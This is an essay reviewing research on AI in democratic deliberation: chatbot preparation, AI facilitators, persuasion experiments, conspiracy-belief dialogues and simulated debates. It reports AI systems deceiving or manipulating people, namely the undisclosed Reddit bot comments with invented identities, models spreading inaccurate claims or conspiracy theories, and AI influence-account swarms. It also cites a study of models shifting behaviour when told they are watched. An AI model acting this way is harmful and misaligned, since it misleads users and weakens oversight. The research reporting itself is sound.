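Li and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, used AI only before the conversation. Their experiment put 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three, each of which discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. Everyone first read a neutral briefing. Participants then spent seven minutes talking with a chatbot, doing a written exercise or watching an unrelated video, and all three members of a group did the same activity. Each group then discussed its policy for ten minutes in a text chat without AI.

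The chatbot and the exercise both covered what people thought and why, what they knew and what they only assumed, and how an opponent might argue. The chatbot's instructions limited it to two or three sentences at a time and forbade it to take sides or to praise or criticise anyone's position. If someone asked for a fact, it suggested looking it up. It could also ask people to explain step by step how the policy would work, as Fernbach's experiments had done. It was allowed to mention a competing consideration where that seemed useful, so a few reasons may have come from the chatbot, but the design left most of the reasoning to the participants.

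Li and colleagues had a language model score every message on a version of the Discourse Quality Index, a coding scheme first used on parliamentary debates. They replaced its category for interruptions with one for whether a message responds to other people. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31) or done the written exercise (d = 0.27). About 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The gain over the video was small, at about 0.23 points per message on a scale that goes above 13. Justification, respect for counterarguments and attempts at compromise were each about a fifth of a standard deviation higher than in the video groups, but no single category rose significantly.

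The gain was largest in the 303 groups that included people on different sides (d = 0.38 compared with the video). In the 88 groups without opponents, the chatbot appeared to make almost no difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain as large as in the mixed groups.

The effects were smaller in participants' own reports. Just after preparing, chatbot users reported more empathy for opponents (d = 0.15) and a better understanding of opponents' reasons (d = 0.17) than people who had done the exercise. By the end of the discussion, the three conditions were similar on most measures. Opinions also changed by about the same amount and in the same direction in all three, which is some evidence that the chatbot did not steer people. But more of the chatbot users changed their rating of the policy during the preparation (30 per cent, compared with 23 per cent of those who did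 the exercise and 17 per cent of those who watched the video). Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot prompted what Goodin calls "deliberation within" and so gave people part of the benefit of a discussion in advance.

The written exercise lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, as explaining a policy had done in Fernbach's experiments. But it left them with slightly more extreme positions than the video did (d = 0.14), and their discussions were no better. Realizing they understood less than they had thought was apparently not enough to make people argue better.

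The benefit may have come from answering someone's questions. Enríquez and colleagues summarise a 2025 experiment by José Ramón Enríquez in which a chatbot asked people for arguments supporting their own position and added no information. Their positions became less extreme, apparently because they considered other perspectives and not because their arguments improved. A simpler possible explanation for Li's result is that typing opinions to a chatbot gave people good practice for typing them to two strangers a few minutes later, which the exercise did not. Comparing the chatbot with a human partner who asked the same questions for seven minutes would show how much of the benefit requires an AI.

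### When the coach's model also scores the transcripts

Li and colleagues used Google's Gemma 4 as both the chatbot and the judge of the discussions. If participants picked up the chatbot's phrases or its habit of weighing one consideration against another, the judge may have favoured messages that resembled its own writing. To test this, Li and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro score all 10,486 messages again. The two models' scores for whole groups correlated at 0.88. But Gemini is also a Google model and may have similar preferences.

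The researchers also took 108 messages from 36 discussions and had three paid raters score each one. The raters' and Gemma's total scores correlated at 0.70 across the 89 messages that both judged relevant to the policy, and were within a point of each other for 48 per cent of them. Agreement was good on how well a message justified its position (0.74), weaker on respect for counterarguments (0.49) and almost absent on respect for the groups a policy affects (0.05).

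A scorer with this much error can still compare the averages of many groups fairly if it errs in the same way in every condition. The human check included only 36 messages from each condition, which is too few to establish this. To test it, human coders who did not know which groups had used the chatbot would have to score a much larger share of the transcripts.

### Machines that supply missing arguments

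A chatbot that asks questions can only work with what people already know or can imagine. In a group that mostly agrees, few members may know the best arguments on the other side, which is one cause of group polarization. Xia, Wang and colleagues tested a "deliberative" AI that supplies such arguments in *Consensus or Diversity?*. It builds typical personas, such as a particular kind of homeowner, from a Dutch climate survey of more than 12,000 people. During a discussion, it identifies whose view is missing, introduces that persona to the group and presents counterarguments with evidence from a prepared collection of documents.

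Xia and colleagues compared it with a "supportive" AI, which summarised common ground and remaining disagreements and then suggested a compromise, much as a conventional facilitator might. It did not flatter anyone or simply agree with the group. Each group of four used both versions, one to discuss compulsory energy improvements to homes and the other to discuss offshore wind farms. In each discussion, the AI posted five messages, one after every two and a half minutes of chat.

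With the deliberative AI, most groups' average opinion became more moderate, and fewer members moved further in the direction their group already favoured. With the supportive AI, two of the four groups became more extreme, most clearly one in which three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. The proposed explanation is plausible, since a summary of what a lopsided group agrees on repeats the majority's arguments.

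The experiment by Xia and colleagues had only 16 participants, all master's students, so each result depends on four groups, and one unusual group could reverse it. The experiment also had no condition without AI. Like-minded groups often polarize unaided, so the supportive AI may have failed to prevent polarization rather than caused it. Xia and colleagues call their findings "descriptive rather than conclusive". They measured opinion change with surveys before and after each discussion, and the quality of deliberation with participants' own ratings. Participants found the deliberative AI better at helping them understand other opinions but no better at promoting respect or empathy.

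*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomized trials, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, who chatted in groups of four or five for ten minutes. A bot introduced arguments by asking "Have you considered" each one and adding a short explanation, but it didn't press anyone to respond. Discussions with the bot covered a broader range of arguments, even when the researchers told participants that it was an AI. Two of the researchers had written the explanations beforehand, which limits the risk of invented facts but requires someone to prepare each topic.

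Both tools supplied some reasons from outside the group, so no member had to defend them. A persona cannot be hurt by the policy or change its mind, and Xia and colleagues suspect that this lack of personal presence limited its social influence. Iordanou and Kuhn's experiment with adolescents somewhat supports this suspicion, because opposing arguments helped more when they came from people known to believe them. Machine-supplied arguments may therefore be most useful to groups that would otherwise hear no opposition, but a poor substitute for inviting an opponent.

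### Facilitators that join the conversation

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as facilitators in groups with real money at stake. In groups of three, each person divided a budget among three charities, discussed it with the group for five minutes, then divided it again. Each group did this three times, with different charities. The researchers used the results to share out $7,200, giving more influence to groups that agreed more. The first study, with 204 people, compared three language models as facilitators. The second, with 675, compared a facilitator that summarised, a facilitator that asked for reasons and watched for premature agreement, and no facilitator.

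The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, partly because the median group in the first round already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after talking. Participants still clearly preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but participation was no more equal in the transcripts than in groups without one. People also wrote slightly fewer messages, 14 per round instead of 15. In the first study, the Gemini-based facilitator wrote an average of 539 words per round, while the three people together wrote 116.

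The AI facilitators also changed where the money went. Groups with the facilitator that asked for reasons gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups without a facilitator, and groups with the summarising one gave it 3.8 points less. Parisi and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that facilitators often repeated an unusual proposal by one member, which gave it more weight. The participants still supplied the proposals and the reasons, but the facilitators affected which ones the group considered. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the effect on any particular charity needs confirmation. The finding is still a reason for caution about summaries, including those a human moderator gives.

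Another trial had a better result on a task with a correct answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to choose the right candidate. Without help, 32.6 per cent did so, compared with 56.5 per cent of groups with a language model as facilitator. The trial tested two versions, one working at the level of individual members and the other at the level of the group, and 26 of 46 groups chose correctly with each. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the odds of a correct choice may have risen by anything from 15 per cent to more than sixfold with each version.

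The two experiments are compatible. A facilitator can help a group find the correct answer when there is one, just as discussion helps people solve Wason's card puzzle. But dividing money among good causes has no correct answer, and a group that already agrees has little need for a facilitator to help it reach consensus.

### Stanford's automated moderator

The largest body of experience comes from a video platform that researchers at Stanford University built to replace the human moderator in each small group of Fishkin's Deliberative Polls. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes how participants join a visible queue, speak for up to 45 seconds each, and vote on when to move to the next item. The platform speaks very little, but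 it privately encourages quiet members to speak and may suggest an argument that the group has hardly discussed. It also intervenes against uncivil language and guides the group in choosing questions for a panel of experts.

Most of what the platform does is timekeeping and turn-taking, which needs no language model. The participants supply most of the reasons, with help from balanced briefing materials that list initial arguments for and against each proposal. Evidence that the platform works is therefore evidence that groups can largely moderate themselves under good rules, but it is little evidence of how well a chatbot would lead a discussion.

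*Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison, relied on participants' ratings. Tessler and colleagues note that people rated automated sessions as highly as human-moderated ones on questions such as whether the group had considered opposing arguments. Ratings alone are weak evidence, however, because participants in Parisi's study felt more included than the transcripts could confirm.

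*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* reports a much larger experiment, in which Fishkin and colleagues measured changes of opinion. In 2021, 962 Americans from a nationally representative sample discussed climate and energy policy in 104 small groups on the platform. Another 661 answered the same questions without taking part. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, and Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on the most divisive ones. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more, while Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power plants. A year later, participants who considered climate important were more likely to want Democrats to control Congress, a link that was almost absent among people who had not taken part. But participants had also read briefings and heard experts, so the experiment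 does not show how much the moderator contributed to these changes.

A trial in Finland isolates that contribution better. Herne and Grönlund, in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, randomly assigned 671 people to discuss drug policy and fuel taxes in one of three ways: face to face with a human moderator, by video call with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. All three groups had the same briefing materials and chance to question experts. People learned about the issues and became less polarized in each condition, and the way they met made little difference overall. Opinion in all three groups moved towards a more liberal drug policy and more sustainable fuel pricing, according to *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, a report from Finland's public innovation fund, Sitra. Gelauff and colleagues report mostly the same result from a randomized comparison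 in Nepal, which used sound without video and had more technical difficulties.

These results are good evidence that automation does not ruin a well-organised Deliberative Poll, but they do not prove that the three formats are equally good. With about 220 people in each Finnish condition, a simple comparison could easily miss a difference smaller than roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which is not much less than the effect of Li's chatbot. The main outcomes also came from surveys, which could miss differences in how people argued if their opinions ended up similar. Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that they have not been able to reproduce online the friendships and mutual understanding that form over coffee and meals. Some people also lack a quiet room or the skills to use the platform.

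### What short sessions with paid strangers leave unknown

Only some of these effects can be put on the same scale. Li's chatbot improved the transcripts by about 0.3 standard deviations and self-reported empathy by about half as much. In the trial whose task had a correct answer, the facilitators had an effect of 0.49 on Cohen's h, which is similar to Cohen's d but used for percentages, with similar benchmarks for small and medium effects. Parisi's second study was large enough to detect an effect on agreement of about 0.19, so its null result is informative despite the high starting level. Argyle's 4-point effect can't be converted without the ratings' standard deviation.

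Even where the scales match, the studies measure different outcomes. Kuhn tested pupils after three years of practice, on a topic they had never discussed. Li measured a discussion held minutes after the preparation, on the same topic. A short preparatory conversation can improve the discussion that follows without teaching people to argue.

The shorter experiments mostly used anonymous strangers who took part for pay or for a course and would probably never meet again. Neighbours on a town forum have histories and reputations, which may make them more careful with one another or lead them to bring old quarrels into the discussion. They are also not paid to finish a conversation, so those willing to spend seven minutes answering a chatbot's questions before posting may be the ones who already think before they post. In Li's experiment, everyone in a group had prepared in the same way, which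 the researchers acknowledge would rarely happen in civic life. It is not yet known whether one well-prepared member improves a discussion among people who have not prepared.

Repeated use could also change the effects. A validating phrase may make people feel understood at first but irritate them after many repetitions, especially once they recognise the assistant's style. Parisi and colleagues suspect that part of the preference for facilitators was due to novelty. The only sign of an effect after a year comes from the Stanford climate experiment, which offered far more than a few minutes of AI help. Argyle's much shorter intervention had no detectable effect after three months. Enríquez and colleagues favour using AI in deliberation, but concede that although its components can work in carefully designed settings, this does not show that they work reliably elsewhere. A town forum could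 find out more by offering an assistant to a random half of its members for a year and coding how members argue with one another, both during that year and after the assistant is removed.

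## AI persuasion and undisclosed AI participants

Researchers designed most of the chatbots and facilitators in those trials to stay neutral. In persuasion experiments, they instruct a language model to argue for one side and measure how far people's opinions move, which is often several points on a 100-point scale. In deliberative theory, it also matters whether people changed their minds because of good reasons, and this is harder to judge when they don't know they are talking to an AI.

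### Why conversational AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. The 76,977 participants, all UK adults, rated a political statement, chatted with one of 19 language models and rated the statement again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by roughly 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

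Larger models were more persuasive, but later training made a bigger difference. A tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

The researchers also randomly assigned the models different rhetorical strategies. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Appealing to the participant's moral values and deep canvassing, in which a campaigner listens at length and exchanges personal stories, were both less effective than the simple instruction to persuade. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion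 change.

More persuasive models and methods tended to produce less accurate claims. Of the 466,769 claims that Hackenburg and colleagues checked, 81 per cent were more accurate than not, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to emphasise information. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition. The false claims did not seem to cause the extra persuasion, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of well-supported ones.

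The link between claims and persuasion might still reflect some other feature of fact-heavy conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the link more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by pitting AI against people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further. The AI wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it.

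Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share they received barely correlated with how strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that people judge other people's arguments strictly, but people can do this only for claims they are able to check. Someone who receives a dozen unfamiliar statistics in a few minutes can't check many of them.

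Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found smaller effects in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on politics in the classroom. Some participants read either a generic message or one tailored to their background and views. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued its case or asked questions that encouraged them to reconsider. Attitudes generally moved by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly increased the effect. The questioning approach was often the weakest.

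Both teams found that tailoring adds little, but their results on conversation differ. In Hackenburg's British experiments, a chat was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message, a difference of about 3 points. Argyle's experiments were large enough to detect a difference of that size but did not find one. This may be because Argyle and colleagues kept the core arguments much the same in every condition, so their chats differed from their messages mainly in form, whereas Hackenburg's chats probably contained more facts than a 200-word message could fit.

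Argyle's participants moved closer to the other side's views but mostly did not come to respect their opponents more. The exception was the chats about the classroom, where the model often produced arguments for tolerance. By contrast, an AI assistant that reworded messages about gun laws increased respect without changing policy views. A tool that promotes either agreement or mutual respect may therefore do nothing for the other.

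### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that talking with GPT-4 Turbo reduced Americans' belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still present two months later. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, and the model responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Psychologists had often assumed that conspiracy theories resist evidence because they meet emotional or social needs.

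In 2026 *Science* attached a warning to the 2024 article by Costello and colleagues on debunking conspiracy theories with AI chatbots. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. That September the team released corrected data on 2,044 believers, which again show a reduction in belief of about 20 per cent. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Brendan Nyhan, who led the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, reproduced the results twice with students at Dartmouth College.

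*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans that tested why the dialogues work by removing possible causes one at a time. In the first, the standard dialogue lowered belief by 10.9 points, compared with only 3.8 points when the model had to persuade without facts or arguments. The effect was not detectably smaller when the model was told to inform people but not persuade them, wrote half as much, or took part in what participants thought was a debate, though these comparisons could miss a difference of less than about 6 points. In the second experiment, a single tailored message had about four-fifths of the dialogue's effect.

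Chatbots' ability to reduce belief in conspiracy theories does not seem to depend on deference to a machine. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect persists when people think the AI is human. A separate team reached a compatible result for theories about health. The chatbots work "not because of but despite being perceived as AI", according to the full title of *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). The method also works on theories that are still emerging, according to *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026).

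The same technique can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. In the first of four experiments, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative. A correction immediately afterwards more than reversed the increase in belief.

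Telling the model to use only accurate information cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points and left the debunking effect at about 11. The increase shrank partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. In the last experiment, one of four newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly did the same without the instruction. Developers can therefore give the truth an advantage it lacks by default, but the advantage is incomplete because a model can select true statements that lead to a false conclusion.

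### Reasons given in order to win

Some of these cases fit easily into Habermas's distinction between communicative action, which seeks understanding, and strategic action, which seeks a result. An operator who has a chatbot promote a conspiracy theory with invented evidence is acting strategically. A chatbot that set out the evidence on both sides, and revised its answer when the user supplied better evidence, would come much closer to communicative action. The persuasion experiments did not test such a chatbot, because the researchers fixed each model's position in advance.

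The debunking dialogues are harder to classify. Suppose the property developer who wants Mill Street closed uses a chatbot to tell a resident that collisions fell by a third after a nearby town closed a similar street. The figure is true and relevant, so it gives the resident a good reason to favour the closure, and an honest campaigner could have sent the same message. But the developer cares only about the result and might have used a false figure if that had worked better.

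Habermas suggested that hidden strategic aims can be recognised by the fact that they fail once the speaker admits them. The conspiracy dialogues largely pass this test. When Costello and colleagues told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, belief in the conspiracy theories still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than without the warning. The developer's chatbot would fail the test if residents stopped listening once they learned who was paying for it.

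Whether persuasion is communicative depends on more than openness about its aims, since a car salesman is open about wanting a sale. It also depends on whether the listener can check the reasons and whether objections have any effect. Participants could raise objections within a limited number of turns, but no objection could change the conclusion the model had to defend. A barrister also has to defend a fixed conclusion, but court proceedings include an opposing barrister and a judge. In a private chat, no third party is present to point out missing evidence, such as a doubling of collisions on the next street.

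The conspiracy dialogues are evidence that people respond to reasons, even on subjects where psychologists had expected them not to. Hackenburg's results show that the reasons need not be true to persuade. Whether such a dialogue helps someone think for themselves depends heavily on how accurate the operator makes it and on what the person reads or hears afterwards.

### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

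On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Few online forums come closer to the kind of argument Habermas described. This attracted researchers at the University of Zurich who wanted to study AI persuasion outside the laboratory.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, university researchers posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts on Reddit's Change My View (CMV) forum without telling the forum. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the number of comments at more than 1,700. The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, according to Willison (2025) in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. Some comments used guesses about the background of the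 user they were replying to, based on that user's earlier posts. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that some comments claimed to come from a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The moderators announced it to members in April 2025 and called it "psychological manipulation" (quoted in Engadget, *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*). Reddit threatened legal action. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Its ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice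 beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules. The researchers replied that the experiment could not have worked if people had known about it, and later agreed not to publish.

That defence implies that the comments fail Habermas's test for hidden aims. Inventing identities was worse than failing to disclose that a machine wrote the comments. Lynn Sanders wanted deliberation to make room for testimony so that groups would listen to people they usually ignore. A false account of an assault is persuasive because other people really had such experiences, and it gives readers a reason to doubt the next survivor who posts.

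A draft of the results reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments usually do. This figure deserves little weight, partly because the human comments used for comparison included hastily written one-liners. A delta also shows only what someone said in public on one day, not whether their opinion changed for good. The invented biographies may have persuaded people more than the arguments did. The researchers withdrew the work, so nobody else can check the data.

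Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, studied the same forum without deceiving anyone. They had three older language models answer posts from before 2016 and compared the answers with human comments that had earned a delta. Nearly all the AI answers contained an expression of trust, such as "I understand your perspective", but few of the human comments did. Paid raters thought the AI answer more likely to change the poster's mind in 83 per cent of comparisons. But the raters were guessing how the posters would react, since the posters never saw the AI answers.

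### Coordinated accounts and influence campaigns

The Zurich researchers studied whether single comments persuade people. A coordinated campaign can also influence people by making an opinion look more popular than it is. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warned in *Science* that "swarms" of AI-run accounts could join online communities, adapt to them and create the appearance of a consensus. Earlier campaigns needed staff to write the posts, which limited the campaigns' size and often made the posts repetitive. Language models remove much of the staffing cost. If the developer's five accounts on the Mill Street forum became five hundred, each with its own style and history, residents might conclude that most of the town wanted the closure.

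The campaigns that investigators have exposed achieved less, though some had an effect. In May 2024 OpenAI reported on five that had used its models and found that none had gained a meaningful audience by doing so. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda website with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI tools. AI let the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects for the same effort, and in a survey experiment the newer articles were about as persuasive as the old ones.

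OpenAI described two more campaigns in October 2026, reported in The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian campaign combined ChatGPT with older methods, including forged leaks and a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Some of its claims spread far enough that officials denied them. In the Iranian campaign, about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under the names of seven fake journalists. The campaign's AI-written comments on social media seem to have drawn little attention.

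In both campaigns, the material that spread furthest relied on an institution or byline that readers might trust. But OpenAI can describe only campaigns that used its products and that it detected, so the most skilful ones may be missing.

A campaign can reach many people without persuading them. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) examined Americans' exposure to Russian accounts on Twitter during the 2016 election. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and the study found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. This result may not apply to AI accounts, which can hold conversations, because the Russian accounts mostly broadcast messages. A campaign can also do harm without persuading anyone if people who learn of it begin to suspect that ordinary opponents are bots.

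### From the laboratory to public debate

In experiments, the persuasive effect of a single conversation mostly fades within months. Hackenburg and colleagues ran contests between AI and human persuaders, then contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to almost nothing. Someone who talks politics with a chatbot every week might keep more of the effect.

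Campaigns would also struggle to get people to have these conversations. The study participants were paid, and few voters would volunteer to spend 15 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. Zhongren Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI persuasion, including the cost of reaching people, would cost a campaign $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with about $100 for traditional methods, but they judged that traditional methods were still much easier to scale up.

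People may also resist a source they consider partisan. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot that argued for economists' consensus views was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

Chatbots have also persuaded voters in experiments conducted before national elections. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, likely Trump voters moved about 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. In a real campaign, the other side would also be making its case, perhaps with the same technology, so the two efforts could partly cancel out.

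All these experiments measured private opinions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came closer to public debate in their fourth experiment, which asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after chatting with a model. After a model argued against the theory, the share of participants willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. Models that argued for the theory changed posting much less, although three of the four had raised belief substantially. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately find plausible. However, the posts were only an exercise, and nobody else read or answered them.

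### Chatbots as a source of election information

Far more people ask a chatbot a question than argue with one instructed to persuade them. In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, 21 per cent of American adults said they had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections. That year, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. In October, 14 per cent of the chatbots' answers were wrong or outdated, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026).

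The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit reported similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

The test did not measure how many voters received a wrong answer or acted on one, or how accurate chatbots are about candidates and policies, where errors are often harder to define. But a mistake about voting can do damage without changing anyone's opinion, because a person who has the wrong deadline may lose the chance to vote. Another resident might have seen and corrected the mistake on a town forum, but in a private chat the voter has to think of checking the answer.

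## Whether language models can deliberate

In nearly all the experiments described so far, a language model talked with people or worked on what they had written. Some researchers propose that models could also hold the discussion among themselves, standing in for citizens who are absent or too numerous to invite. A town could then have a debate on any question within minutes. The value of such a debate depends on whether a model can give reasons in the sense deliberative theory requires, and on how groups of models behave when they discuss a policy.

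### Who answers for a model's words

Monti (2024), in *AI Enters Public Discourse*, argues that a language model cannot properly make any of Habermas's three validity claims, to truth, rightness and sincerity. Its statements about the world derive from its training data, and it has no experience of its own to check them against. It cannot judge what is right by shared norms because it does not live among the people who share them. Listeners judge sincerity by whether people act as they speak, but they cannot judge a model this way because it only writes.

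A chatbot that corrects an error in one conversation may repeat it in the next, because the correction does not normally change the model. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot to make the case for closing Mill Street, and it writes that half the pupils walk to school along that street. The resident replies that the council counted one in five, and the chatbot corrects the figure. It may still give the old figure to the next resident who asks. If a neighbour had made the same correction, others could hold them to the new figure from then on. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, accepts that chatbots adapt to what users write, but denies that they reflect on and revise the norms guiding them, as communicative action requires.

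The argument about truth has weakened since 2024, because many models can now check a claim by searching the web or running calculations. The other two arguments have held up better. Even if a model can find the council's traffic count, it is not a neighbour whose street might close, and residents have no record of its conduct to judge its sincerity by.

Monti still sees a role for models in public debate. Their text can clarify a difficult idea, summarise opposing views, raise a point that everyone has missed or help people who struggle to put their case into words. Habermas thought that animals take part in human life without being responsible for what they do, so the responsibility falls on the humans around them. Monti applies similar reasoning to models and concludes that people who bring a model's text into a debate should disclose where it came from and be ready to defend its claims.

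This works well for the traffic count, which a resident can check before posting it, but less well for "I say that as someone who drives there every day", which only someone who drives there can vouch for. Monti also spreads the responsibility across company owners, developers, users and people who share the text, which could leave a reader with no particular person to question. If models debate one another and nobody reads the result closely, nobody has taken responsibility for it.

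Monti's later article raises a further difficulty. People who use chatbots to put their needs into words may gradually come to judge those needs in the chatbot's vocabulary. If so, someone who vouched for a model's text would be checking it against ideas that came partly from the model.

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* examines whether models behave as if they were acting strategically. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates on whether AI is conscious among four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, varying what the prompt said about who was watching. The agents' vocabulary became about 24 to 25 per cent more varied over the debate when the prompt said that someone was monitoring and evaluating them. The increase was 22 per cent when the monitor was an automated system, and 18 per cent when human researchers were only an audience.

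Covas and Hidalgo Toledo call this functionally analogous to strategic action, without claiming that models have intentions. But they cite changes in word variety and message length, and people who honestly want to be understood also adapt their style to their listeners. The experiment is better evidence that a model's output depends on how a prompt describes the situation, which is a problem for anyone surveying a model's opinions.

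### Simulated debates and digital stand-ins

The communication scholars John Rountree and John Gastil (2026) propose using language models to simulate whole deliberations. In their example, GPT-4o invents ten participants with different stakes in an issue, checks which viewpoints are missing and revises the list. It then writes small-group discussions in which these characters identify the values at stake, suggest policies, weigh the drawbacks of each and rank them. In a trial run on mental health in schools, a simulated teacher asked who would see pupils' records, and a simulated head teacher mentioned pupils who did not want their parents to know.

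Rountree and Gastil want simulations to support human deliberation, but oppose using them to make decisions or replace efforts to include marginalised groups. They suggest that trainee moderators could practise on a simulated group that reacts to what they say. They also imagine a health official in a new pandemic who simulates a debate about travel restrictions, then sends a summary to the affected communities and collects their comments within 72 hours.

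A trainee moderator needs only a plausible conversation, but the health official needs the simulated worries to resemble real ones, because the summary will shape what people comment on. In Parisi's experiments with charitable donations, a facilitator's summaries seemed to affect which proposals a group took seriously, which suggests how an unrealistic simulation could skew those comments. Rountree and Gastil themselves leave open whether a simulation can match the quality of judgment that real deliberation produces.

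A related proposal would give each citizen a digital stand-in, a model that predicts what that person would choose on questions they have no time to study. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, tested the idea with 267 Brazilians. During the 2022 presidential election, these participants had chosen online between pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the participants, then had the models predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education, location and political leaning.

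The best model was right 77 per cent of the time and three others about 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions tended to be more accurate than assuming that people always prefer their own candidate's proposals. All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. These models are now several generations old, so their accuracy is mainly of historical interest.

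Better predictions would not solve the problem for deliberative theory, because the models predicted choices people made without discussing the proposals, and discussion is supposed to be able to change such choices. Using a model to stand in for someone based on their age, education and politics also treats them as typical of a category, whereas Sanders wanted deliberation to include testimony so that people could speak for themselves. If Lafont is right that citizens need not defer to a mini-public they did not join, they have even less reason to defer to a simulated discussion with no citizens in it.

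### How the Deliberative Reason Index works

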